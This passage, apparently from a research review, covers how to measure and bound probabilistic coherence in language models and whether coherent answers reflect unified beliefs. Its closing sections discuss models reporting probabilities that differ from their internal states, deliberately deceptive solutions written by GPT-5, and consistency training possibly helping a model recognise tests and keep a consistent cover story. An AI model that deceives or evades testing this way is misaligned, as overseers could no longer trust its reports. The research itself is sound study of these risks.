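With an average violation of 0.002 across 3,000 sampled groups, the true average could be as high as about 0.013, and up to 13% of all such groups could have a violation above 0.1.

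Counting the violations usually gives a much tighter limit. If a share r of all groups violate a rule by more than the chosen threshold, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent groups is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.1% of groups contain a violation, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 groups is just under 5%. Finding none therefore limits the violation rate to about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The usual shortcut for this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of groups sampled. One violation in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

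The groups have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Paleka and colleagues released a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks on events up to 2028, but built them from only 900 questions. Passing them all would not justify the 0.1% limit, because one misunderstood question can affect several checks. Andrews and Sarkar drew two stocks from each date and calculated their margins of error by date, which allows for related errors on the same day. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an evaluation system that found no false alarms among 20 independent components, which limits the false-alarm rate to 13.9%. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units would give 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

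### Questions from another source

Neither limit applies to questions sampled differently. Suppose a model is coherent about rivers, but its credences in a claim about a court case and in the claim's negation sum to 1.4. A sample of river questions, however large, will show no violations.

The limits carry over if the new questions differ from the sample only in how common each kind is. If users ask each kind of question at most k times as often as it appears in the sample, the violation rate on their questions is at most k times as high. A limit of 0.1% becomes 5% when k is 50. The sample provides no limit for kinds of questions it left out.

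Failure rates can differ greatly even between templates in a single test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, judged by the majority of eight answers per trial, had no failures in 100,000 trials on each of four question templates, but the model did fail on other templates. Failures were also concentrated on particular inputs, and more so when the majority vote covered more answers.

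A low violation rate can still produce many contradictions in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, so a rate of 0.1% over a million groups means about 1,000 violations. If the violation rate is r, the chance of at least one violation in n groups is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 groups when r is 0.1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of this form to predict the worst result among unseen queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the worst queries in a test to query volumes up to 1,000 times as large.

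These calculations treat future questions as random draws, but people choose what to ask. Someone who gets a surprising answer is more likely to ask the opposite question as a check, and surprising answers may be the ones most likely to be inconsistent. A bettor looks for the worst contradiction available, so having 99.9% of groups consistent gives little protection if the rest are easy to find.

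### Searching for violations

The tester should therefore search for contradictions as well as sample at random. A program or a second model can propose groups of questions, keep those that produce large violations, and vary them. Promising targets include subjects where the model is unsure of the facts, long loops of comparisons, and prompts with irrelevant remarks, which raised violations in Andrews and Sarkar's study. The search results can't be used to estimate how often violations occur, because the search selects for them. If the trainer uses these violations for further training, the next test needs a new search.

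A search that finds no incoherence is informative only if it would probably have found some in an incoherent model. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence when a search finds nothing. The paper is about harmful outputs, but the same calculation applies to contradictions. Suppose a search finds a serious contradiction in 90% of models that are coherent only on their training patterns, and in 10% of models that are coherent more widely. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is coherent only on its training patterns fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Kaur's figures, it would take about 4,400 random questions, all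 without a failure, to shift the odds that much between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the search found a contradiction in 90% of both kinds of model, finding nothing would be no evidence either way.

The tester can estimate these success rates by running the search on models already known to be coherent or incoherent. The incoherent model could be one trained on a single negation phrase and a single subject, and the coherent one could be the program described earlier that answers from a stored list of possible worlds.

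### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models have trained on negation pairs about rivers in a yes/no format. The patched model has learned little beyond the training pattern, while in the general model coherence has spread. Unless marked otherwise in the table, the figures are average arbitrage profits at fixed prices. Each comes from enough groups and training runs that the differences discussed are unlikely to be due to chance.

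| Test | Untrained | Task only | Anchor only | Patched model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New negation pairs about rivers | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| The same with a new phrase for "not" | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.008 |
| Negation pairs about court cases | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Conjunction and transitivity, rivers | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
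| Conjunction, court cases, numerical answers | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| The same, averaging nine runs | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Correct answers on new facts | 62% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Brier score on new facts | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Average informativeness | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Searches that find a profit above 0.10 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 22% |

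The patched and general models both do very well on new negation pairs about rivers, but the new phrase for "not" separates them. With that phrase, the patched model's profit rises to 0.060, close to the anchor-only model's 0.072, so the penalty mainly taught it to handle one phrase. On court cases, the penalty hardly helped the patched model, while the general model kept most of its improvement.

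On conjunction and transitivity, the patched model does slightly better than the task-only model but worse than the untrained and anchor-only models. This small advantage is not evidence that the penalty helped, because the anchor alone produced a larger one. With the task-only model as the only control, the result would have looked like transfer.

Conjunctions about court cases with numerical answers differ from the training queries in rule, subject and format all at once. The general model's profit is about a third of the untrained model's, so coherence has spread but is incomplete. Averaging nine runs cuts the general model's profit by more than half, which means much of the remaining profit was noise. Averaging barely reduces the patched model's contradictions, because they are stable across runs.

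The share of correct answers is similar for all the trained models. The general model also has the best Brier score and moderate informativeness, so it hasn't become coherent by answering 0.5 to everything or by giving only extreme probabilities. The patched model is more confident without being more accurate, which suggests overconfidence. The searches confirm the difference between the two models, but about one in five attempts to find a serious contradiction in the general model still succeeds.

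### Misleading passes and failures

The first four problems in this table mainly cause false positives, where a result suggests that coherence has spread when it hasn't. The last two cause false negatives, where a test records a violation even though the model answered reasonably.

| Problem | Why it misleads | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| All answers near 0.5 | Negation and paraphrase checks pass | Informativeness near 0, Brier score near 0.25 |
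| All answers near 0 or 1 | Most checks pass exactly, so the median violation is near zero | Informativeness near 1; violations are rare but very large |
| Leaked templates | Test questions share sentence frames with training questions | Violations rise sharply when the frame changes |
| Answer-token errors | The recorded credence isn't the model's answer | Accuracy well below chance, or formats whose answers barely correlate |
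| Ambiguous negations | The two statements aren't exact opposites | Human readers disagree; a clearer wording removes the violation |
| Natural-language conditionals | "If A then B" doesn't mean "A is false or B is true" | The answer is close to the credence in B given A |

Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent training queries from leaking into the test set. "The Danube is shorter than the Nile" and "the Nile is longer than the Danube" are worded differently but state the same fact, so the tester should compare facts and sentence frames as well as text.

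Answer-token errors can be hard to notice. If the program swaps "yes" and "no", credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in a statement and its negation become 0.3 and 0.7. These still sum to 1, so negation checks pass and the error shows up only in accuracy. In another of Dragonevskiy's failed measurements, a model's reasoning-mode prompt format used up the first answer token, the one the program read. The check on the total probability of valid answer words did not detect this, but comparing answers across formats did. Errors in reading written answers can also create violations that aren't real. Potash corrected the recorded values of 125 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 after improving the program that extracted the numbers, and checked each correction by hand.

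Ambiguous negations often involve the scope of "not". "The court did not reverse the ruling because of new evidence" could mean that new evidence led the court to leave the ruling alone, or that the court reversed it for some other reason. The court reversed the ruling only on the second reading, so a model could reasonably give the sentence a credence that doesn't fit the test's rule.

A test based on classical logic can count sensible answers about conditionals as violations. If a fair die is rolled, most people would give the sentence "if the number is even, it is a six" a probability of 1/3, because one of the three even numbers is a six. In classical logic, the sentence is true whenever the number is odd or a six, which has a probability of 4/6, so the test would count 1/3 as a violation. The tester can avoid this by asking for the probability that the number is odd or a six, or by asking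 for the probability of a six given an even number and applying the product rule.

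## Whether coherent answers come from one set of beliefs

A model could pass all the tests in the previous section by working out every answer from a single set of credences, in which case its answers to new questions would also be coherent. But a model with many separate habits that happen to agree on the tested questions would also pass, and it could contradict itself on new ones. Theorists have given reasons to expect training to produce a single set of credences and reasons to expect it not to.

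### One minimum or many

An incoherence penalty alone doesn't favour any particular set of credences. Suppose the penalty covers everything one can say about rain and a late bus using "and", "or" and "not". These three models all reduce it to zero:

| | Rain | Late bus | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

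Any other weights for the four possible worlds would give the same penalty, so every coherent assignment of credences minimizes it. The penalty doesn't depend on credences in unprobed propositions.

An anchor narrows the choice of coherent credences. If records of past Saturdays fix the credence in rain at 0.5 and the credence in a late bus at 0.3, the credence that both happen can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The loss has a single minimum only when the anchored credences determine all the others, as the credences in a spanning set do.

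*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets a much stricter requirement for Scientist AI, the proposed goal-free predictor mentioned earlier. Its training objective must have exactly one minimum, the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities one gets by starting from a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and updating on a fixed dataset. If Q is the predictor and P the posterior, the objective J is never negative, and

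J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y given x) = P(y given x) for every permitted query

The permitted queries form a fixed list, limited only by length. A predictor that reached this minimum would be coherent on all of them, because one distribution would supply every answer. But training can evaluate only a sample of the list, and the requirement doesn't ensure that a predictor close to the posterior on the sample is also close to it on the other queries. The paper also acknowledges that computing the exact posterior generally takes too much computation, and that no real predictor will represent a fully consistent distribution.

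### What the accuracy argument proves

The paper assumes, without proving it, that the compositional structure of language carries learning to unseen queries. Someone who understands "the Nile is longer than the Danube" and the word "not" can understand the negation without having met it before. The paper adds that many kinds of data constrain the meaning of each statement. The words "compound C has property P" can appear in a question about the compound, in a record that some author made the claim, and in translations, measurements and contradictions of it. A predictor that gave the words a nonstandard meaning in one of these places would fit the rest of the evidence less well.

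The formal results depend on further premises:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the objective's only minimum | Requirement |
| The predictor reads unseen statements as intended, or treats their meaning as uncertain | Assumption |
| Its answers approach the posterior on the queries people ask in use | Assumption |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved from the assumption about queries in use |
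| On statements that follow from the data, its verdicts approach those of the ideal posterior | Proved from the requirement, given enough data and computation |

The paper's result about confident answers follows directly from its assumption that differences of any fixed size between an answer and the posterior become rare as training continues. Suppose an answer counts as unsupported if it is above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. Every such answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, so unsupported answers must become rare too.

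The same assumption, that the predictor approaches the posterior on new queries, would give approximate coherence. If the credences in A and not A are each within 0.02 of the posterior, their sum is within 0.04 of 1. But this assumes most of what an argument for spread has to show. The assumption also weights queries by how often people ask them, so a predictor could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about negations that hardly anyone asks about.

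The result about statements that follow from the data covers, for example, the output of a computation, but the paper notes that most statements don't follow from the data. It tries to extend the result by observing that "the posterior probability of a late bus is below 0.4" is a mathematical claim with a definite answer, even though the bus's arrival is uncertain. That is correct, but judging the claim reliably could require the same computation that makes the posterior intractable.

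The assumption about meaning can at least be tested. The paper suggests comparing answers across paraphrases and translations, checking contradictions and entailments, and using pairs of queries that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim. Passing these tests would support the assumption for the kinds of statement tested.

### Compression

Another reason to expect consistency to spread is that one consistent picture can take less space to store than many separate answers. For example, comparing the lengths of 20 rivers pair by pair gives 190 answers. Storing each answer separately takes 190 bits, but storing the rivers' order by length takes only about 61. A model with limited capacity would therefore do better to learn the order, and it would then satisfy transitivity on comparisons it had never seen.

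Alphabetical order takes even less information to store, since a short rule generates it. Training on known lengths would rule it out because it gets many comparisons wrong. An incoherence penalty would leave it in place because it is consistent, so compression favours the truth only when the model also has facts to fit.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop a formal version of this idea. By "coherence" they mean how well a model's answers predict one another, which is different from obeying the laws of probability. They score a set of answers by adding up

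log₂ P(answer | the answers before it)

where a pretrained model supplies the probabilities. Reversing the sign gives the number of bits needed to describe the whole set.

In their example, the pretrained model gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the best-scoring pair of answers, although mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30) and ketchup is more likely on fries. Choosing this pair replaces a 30% chance with a definite answer, whereas coherent credences would keep the original probabilities. Predictability can even favour contradictions, since answering "yes" to both a statement and its negation would be highly predictable for a model that ignores "not".

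Qiu and colleagues do prove that short descriptions help accuracy carry over to new questions. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe all the answers, and suppose that N questions, drawn at random from the full set, have known answers. Then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those N questions differs from accuracy on the full set by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

With 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.15 when L is 20 bits and 0.32 when it is 100. At 1,000 bits the formula gives more than 1, so it sets no limit. The theorem holds because few sets of answers have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the known answers well and the others badly by chance.

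This result is about accuracy and requires known answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimising predictability alone can achieve the same thing, because the pretrained model already contains information from its training data. They prove that the pretrained model closest to the real source of the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of this kind, but note that a method with the best guarantee may still do worse than others in typical cases.

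Their experiments offer some support. Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly answered 100 school maths problems. Each prompt included some of its current answers to the other problems. After 40 rounds, its average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 problems left out of the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, some runs settled on a narrow set of predictable but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using only the original prompt. They didn't test whether the model's credences obeyed the laws of probability.

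One objection is that the method could instead find a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that most falsehoods are hard to reconcile with the rest of what the model learned in pretraining, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their reply seems convincing for claims that conflict with a great deal of text, but much less so for mistakes that most writers share.

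Pres and colleagues' position paper on self-consistency gives a more practical argument for training on relations between answers. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. It could produce consistency by itself if the world behind the data were regular, the model flexible enough and the data broad enough. But they doubt that data can grow much further, and contradictions persist. They hope that learning some relations will help with others, but this remains untested. They also acknowledge that too much consistency could make a model rigid where its answers should depend on context.

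### Two authors who disagree

Compression can also preserve contradictions. Specifying one exception among the 190 river comparisons takes about 8 bits, so a model gains by storing the exception whenever doing so saves more than that in predicting text. If authors disagree, a good compression of their writing has to record which kinds of author make which claims.

Dragonevskiy proves that for this reason a perfect next-token predictor can contradict itself. Imagine a collection of text by two authors in equal shares. Author 1 always asserts a claim and Author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes formally 80% of the time, and Author 2 writes informally 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a formal passage has a 0.8 chance of being by Author 1, so a perfect predictor gives these credences:

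| Style of the question | Claim | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Informal | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row sums to 1, so the answers pass a negation test within either style. But someone who sells a bet at 0.8 in the formal style and buys the same bet at 0.2 in the informal style is guaranteed a profit of 0.3 per unit staked, half the gap. In general, if a formal passage is by Author 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and by Author 2 with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the two credences differ by ρ.

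More data won't close the gap, because these credences are the best possible predictions. Giving 0.5 in both styles would be consistent, but it would raise the average prediction loss from 0.72 to 1 bit per assertion. If training on this text continued with a penalty of λ times half the gap, the penalty would conflict with the prediction loss. With the prediction loss in natural logarithms, λ = 0.3 would narrow the gap only from 0.6 to about 0.49, and closing it completely would require λ of at least 1.2.

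The earlier objection that style is evidence about who is writing applies here, and the predictor has made no mistake about the text. Dragonevskiy replied that a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. If we know that Author 1 is right about such matters 90% of the time, a forecaster should give the claim a probability of 0.9 in either style. The predictor's 0.8 and 0.2 are instead the probabilities that an author writing in each style would assert the claim.

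The reply depends on the two wordings being equivalent. "Is the bridge still closed?" suggests the bridge was closed earlier, so a model may reasonably answer it differently from "Is the bridge closed?" Dragonevskiy allows for this by applying the rule only to wordings that whoever deploys the model has declared equivalent.

Dragonevskiy goes further and concludes that only a loss term comparing answers across contexts can remove the defect, which seems too strong. Where the truth is known, training the answer in each style towards it would make the two answers agree at the optimum, without comparing them. Scientist AI offers another route, because its dataset would record "Author 1 asserted the claim" separately from the claim itself. The predictor could then account for what both authors wrote while assigning the claim a single probability. The proposal specifies what this conversion of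 the data must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method.

The theorem also doesn't establish why real models give different answers in different formats. Dragonevskiy found such gaps before training and notes that they fit the theorem, but that fitting a pattern afterwards isn't a test. Researchers could test this explanation by training small models on text by two authors, varying how strongly style predicts authorship, and checking whether the gap follows ρ.

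### Is coherence part of belief or a standard for it?

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, we could say that it has incoherent beliefs, that it has no settled belief on the matter, or that the numbers describe only its answers. Philosophers have defended versions of each view, and the views lead to different expectations about training.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) treat coherence as a norm for beliefs a model already has. Their definition of a model's credence extends the yes/no formula to other ways of agreeing and disagreeing, such as "yeah" and "never". They deliberately do not require the credences in a statement and its negation to sum to 1. On their account, the 0.7 and 0.5 are therefore real credences that together violate the norm.

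But the norm applies only to some models. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective, whereas other mental states can be false without being defective. For example, falsely believing that you are a head chef is an error, but imagining it isn't. The internal states of a purely pretrained model serve to predict text, and a false picture of the world might do that better than a true one if it were simpler. So such a model isn't irrational when it contradicts itself. Once developers fine-tune it to be truthful, its states aim at truth, and the accuracy-dominance argument then gives it a reason to be coherent.

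This makes contradictions in current models' answers hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model was first trained on contradictory text, so an incoherent answer may show that it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining models on artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency. They report that in related experiments, models' probabilities appeared to reflect how inconsistent the text was.

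They are more doubtful about norms for updating, because they don't think anything yet counts as evidence for a language model. That view seems hard to maintain when a model reads a weather forecast in its prompt and then answers a question about rain.

Coherence has a different role for Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They ask when something inside a model deserves to count as a belief, and give four standards:

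- Accuracy: it tends to match the facts.
- Coherence: its verdicts on related statements fit together.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

All four come in degrees, so a small violation of the negation rule would count only slightly against belief. If a model gave the same answer to nearly every statement and its negation, as one of Calanzone and colleagues' models did, there would be little reason to think it had beliefs about those statements. Coherence therefore helps to determine whether there are beliefs at all, but it isn't enough by itself, since the alphabetical rule for rivers is also perfectly coherent.

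Herrmann and Levinstein also deny that we can infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. A next-token predictor might track the truth for the same reason. Herrmann and Levinstein could agree with Hofweber and colleagues that a pretrained model represents the world accurately, and still disagree about whether those representations are beliefs. Some of this dispute is about how to use the word "belief".

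One can also treat coherence as a property of responses rather than beliefs, as Andrews and Sarkar do. Dragonevskiy even defines a model's understanding of a set of words by its answers. The model understands the words to a given degree if a bettor restricted to small groups of statements can't guarantee more than a given profit. This approach is sensible if you only want to know whether a set of forecasts is safe to use.

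Its weakness is that it gives little guidance about questions nobody has asked. Of the two programs mentioned earlier, one answers from 1,000 stored possible worlds, and the other sets the credence in a negation to 1 minus the credence in the positive statement. Both pass every negation test. The first will also be coherent on conjunctions and transitivity, but the second may not be. To predict how far coherence will extend, we need to know how a system produces its answers, whether or not we call what we find beliefs.

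### What internal probes could add

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work badly on language models. An experimenter can let a person choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if the bus is late, to find out which they think is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and restart the model in exactly the same state.

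A probe is a small program, like the classifiers described earlier, used to infer from these internal numbers alone whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers have used similar methods to recover the board state from a model trained on the game Othello.

Probes could help explain why a model gives different probabilities for the same claim in different formats. Suppose it answers 0.8 in one format and 0.5 in another. If a reliable probe reads about 0.8 for both, the model probably has one credence and distorts it when answering in the second format. Training could then remove the gap by correcting how the model answers in that format, with little effect on anything else. If the probe reads 0.8 and 0.5, the disagreement is already present in the internal states that the probe measures.

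Changing the internal numbers would be a stronger test. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to A and 0.7 to B, and researchers alter the state that seems to represent A so that its credence in A drops to 0.2. If all its answers draw on that state, the others should follow:

| Proposition | Before the change | Coherent answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Not A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A paraphrase of A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
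| A and B | Between 0.6 and 0.7 | At most 0.2 |

If "not A" stayed at 0.1, the model would have to be storing or computing that answer separately. A similar test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to train the model on one new fact and check whether its answers to related questions change accordingly. Pres and colleagues include this kind of updating among the relations that training should enforce.

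Running these tests before and after consistency training would show whether the penalty joined separate stores of information or only adjusted the answers. Dragonevskiy measured only answers, so either change could explain the improvement on transitivity.

As described earlier, a probe can track some other feature, such as alphabetical order, instead of truth. And if a probe is trained to give consistent results, those results aren't evidence that the model is consistent, since the training would have produced the consistency. It would be better to train the probe on known facts about one subject, without any consistency rule, and then test whether its readings are coherent on another subject.

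### When reports and internal states differ

An incoherence penalty acts on the probabilities a model reports. Suppose a model internally represents a claim as 90% likely but reports 30% for the claim and 70% for its negation. These reports pass the negation test, and if the model adjusts its other reports to match, they pass every other coherence test too. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition of credence fails for a model that can lie, because the definition covers only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal.

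*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a partial remedy. A component called the Explainer writes out the intermediate statements behind a prediction, and the predictor gives each a probability. If a rationale looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, these probabilities should conflict and the loss should rise. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't cover beliefs a model can't put into words. Its accuracy results also don't rule out knowledge that stays in the model's internal layers and never affects an answer.

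False reports become harder to sustain as training covers more relations, provided that some answers are anchored to known truths. To stay consistent, a model that falsely reports the Danube as longer than the Nile must also misreport at least one of their lengths, and an anchor on those lengths would penalise that error. In a subject with no anchors, a consistent set of false answers receives no penalty.

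An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that comparing answers can still sometimes expose deception. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to sets of related maths problems and solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately. But the honest solutions helped the model predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. GPT-5 was instructed to write the deceptive solutions and wrote them one at a time, and a model that had learned to deceive might coordinate its errors better.

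Pres and colleagues raise the possibility that consistency training itself could encourage this. If a model must describe its own behaviour consistently in many settings, it may do so most compactly by forming a single representation of what it is and how people treat it. That could help it recognise when someone is testing it. They still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee on balance, because a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report its own deception. That benefit depends on the training rewarding accurate descriptions, because a model penalised only for contradictions could do equally well with a consistent cover story.
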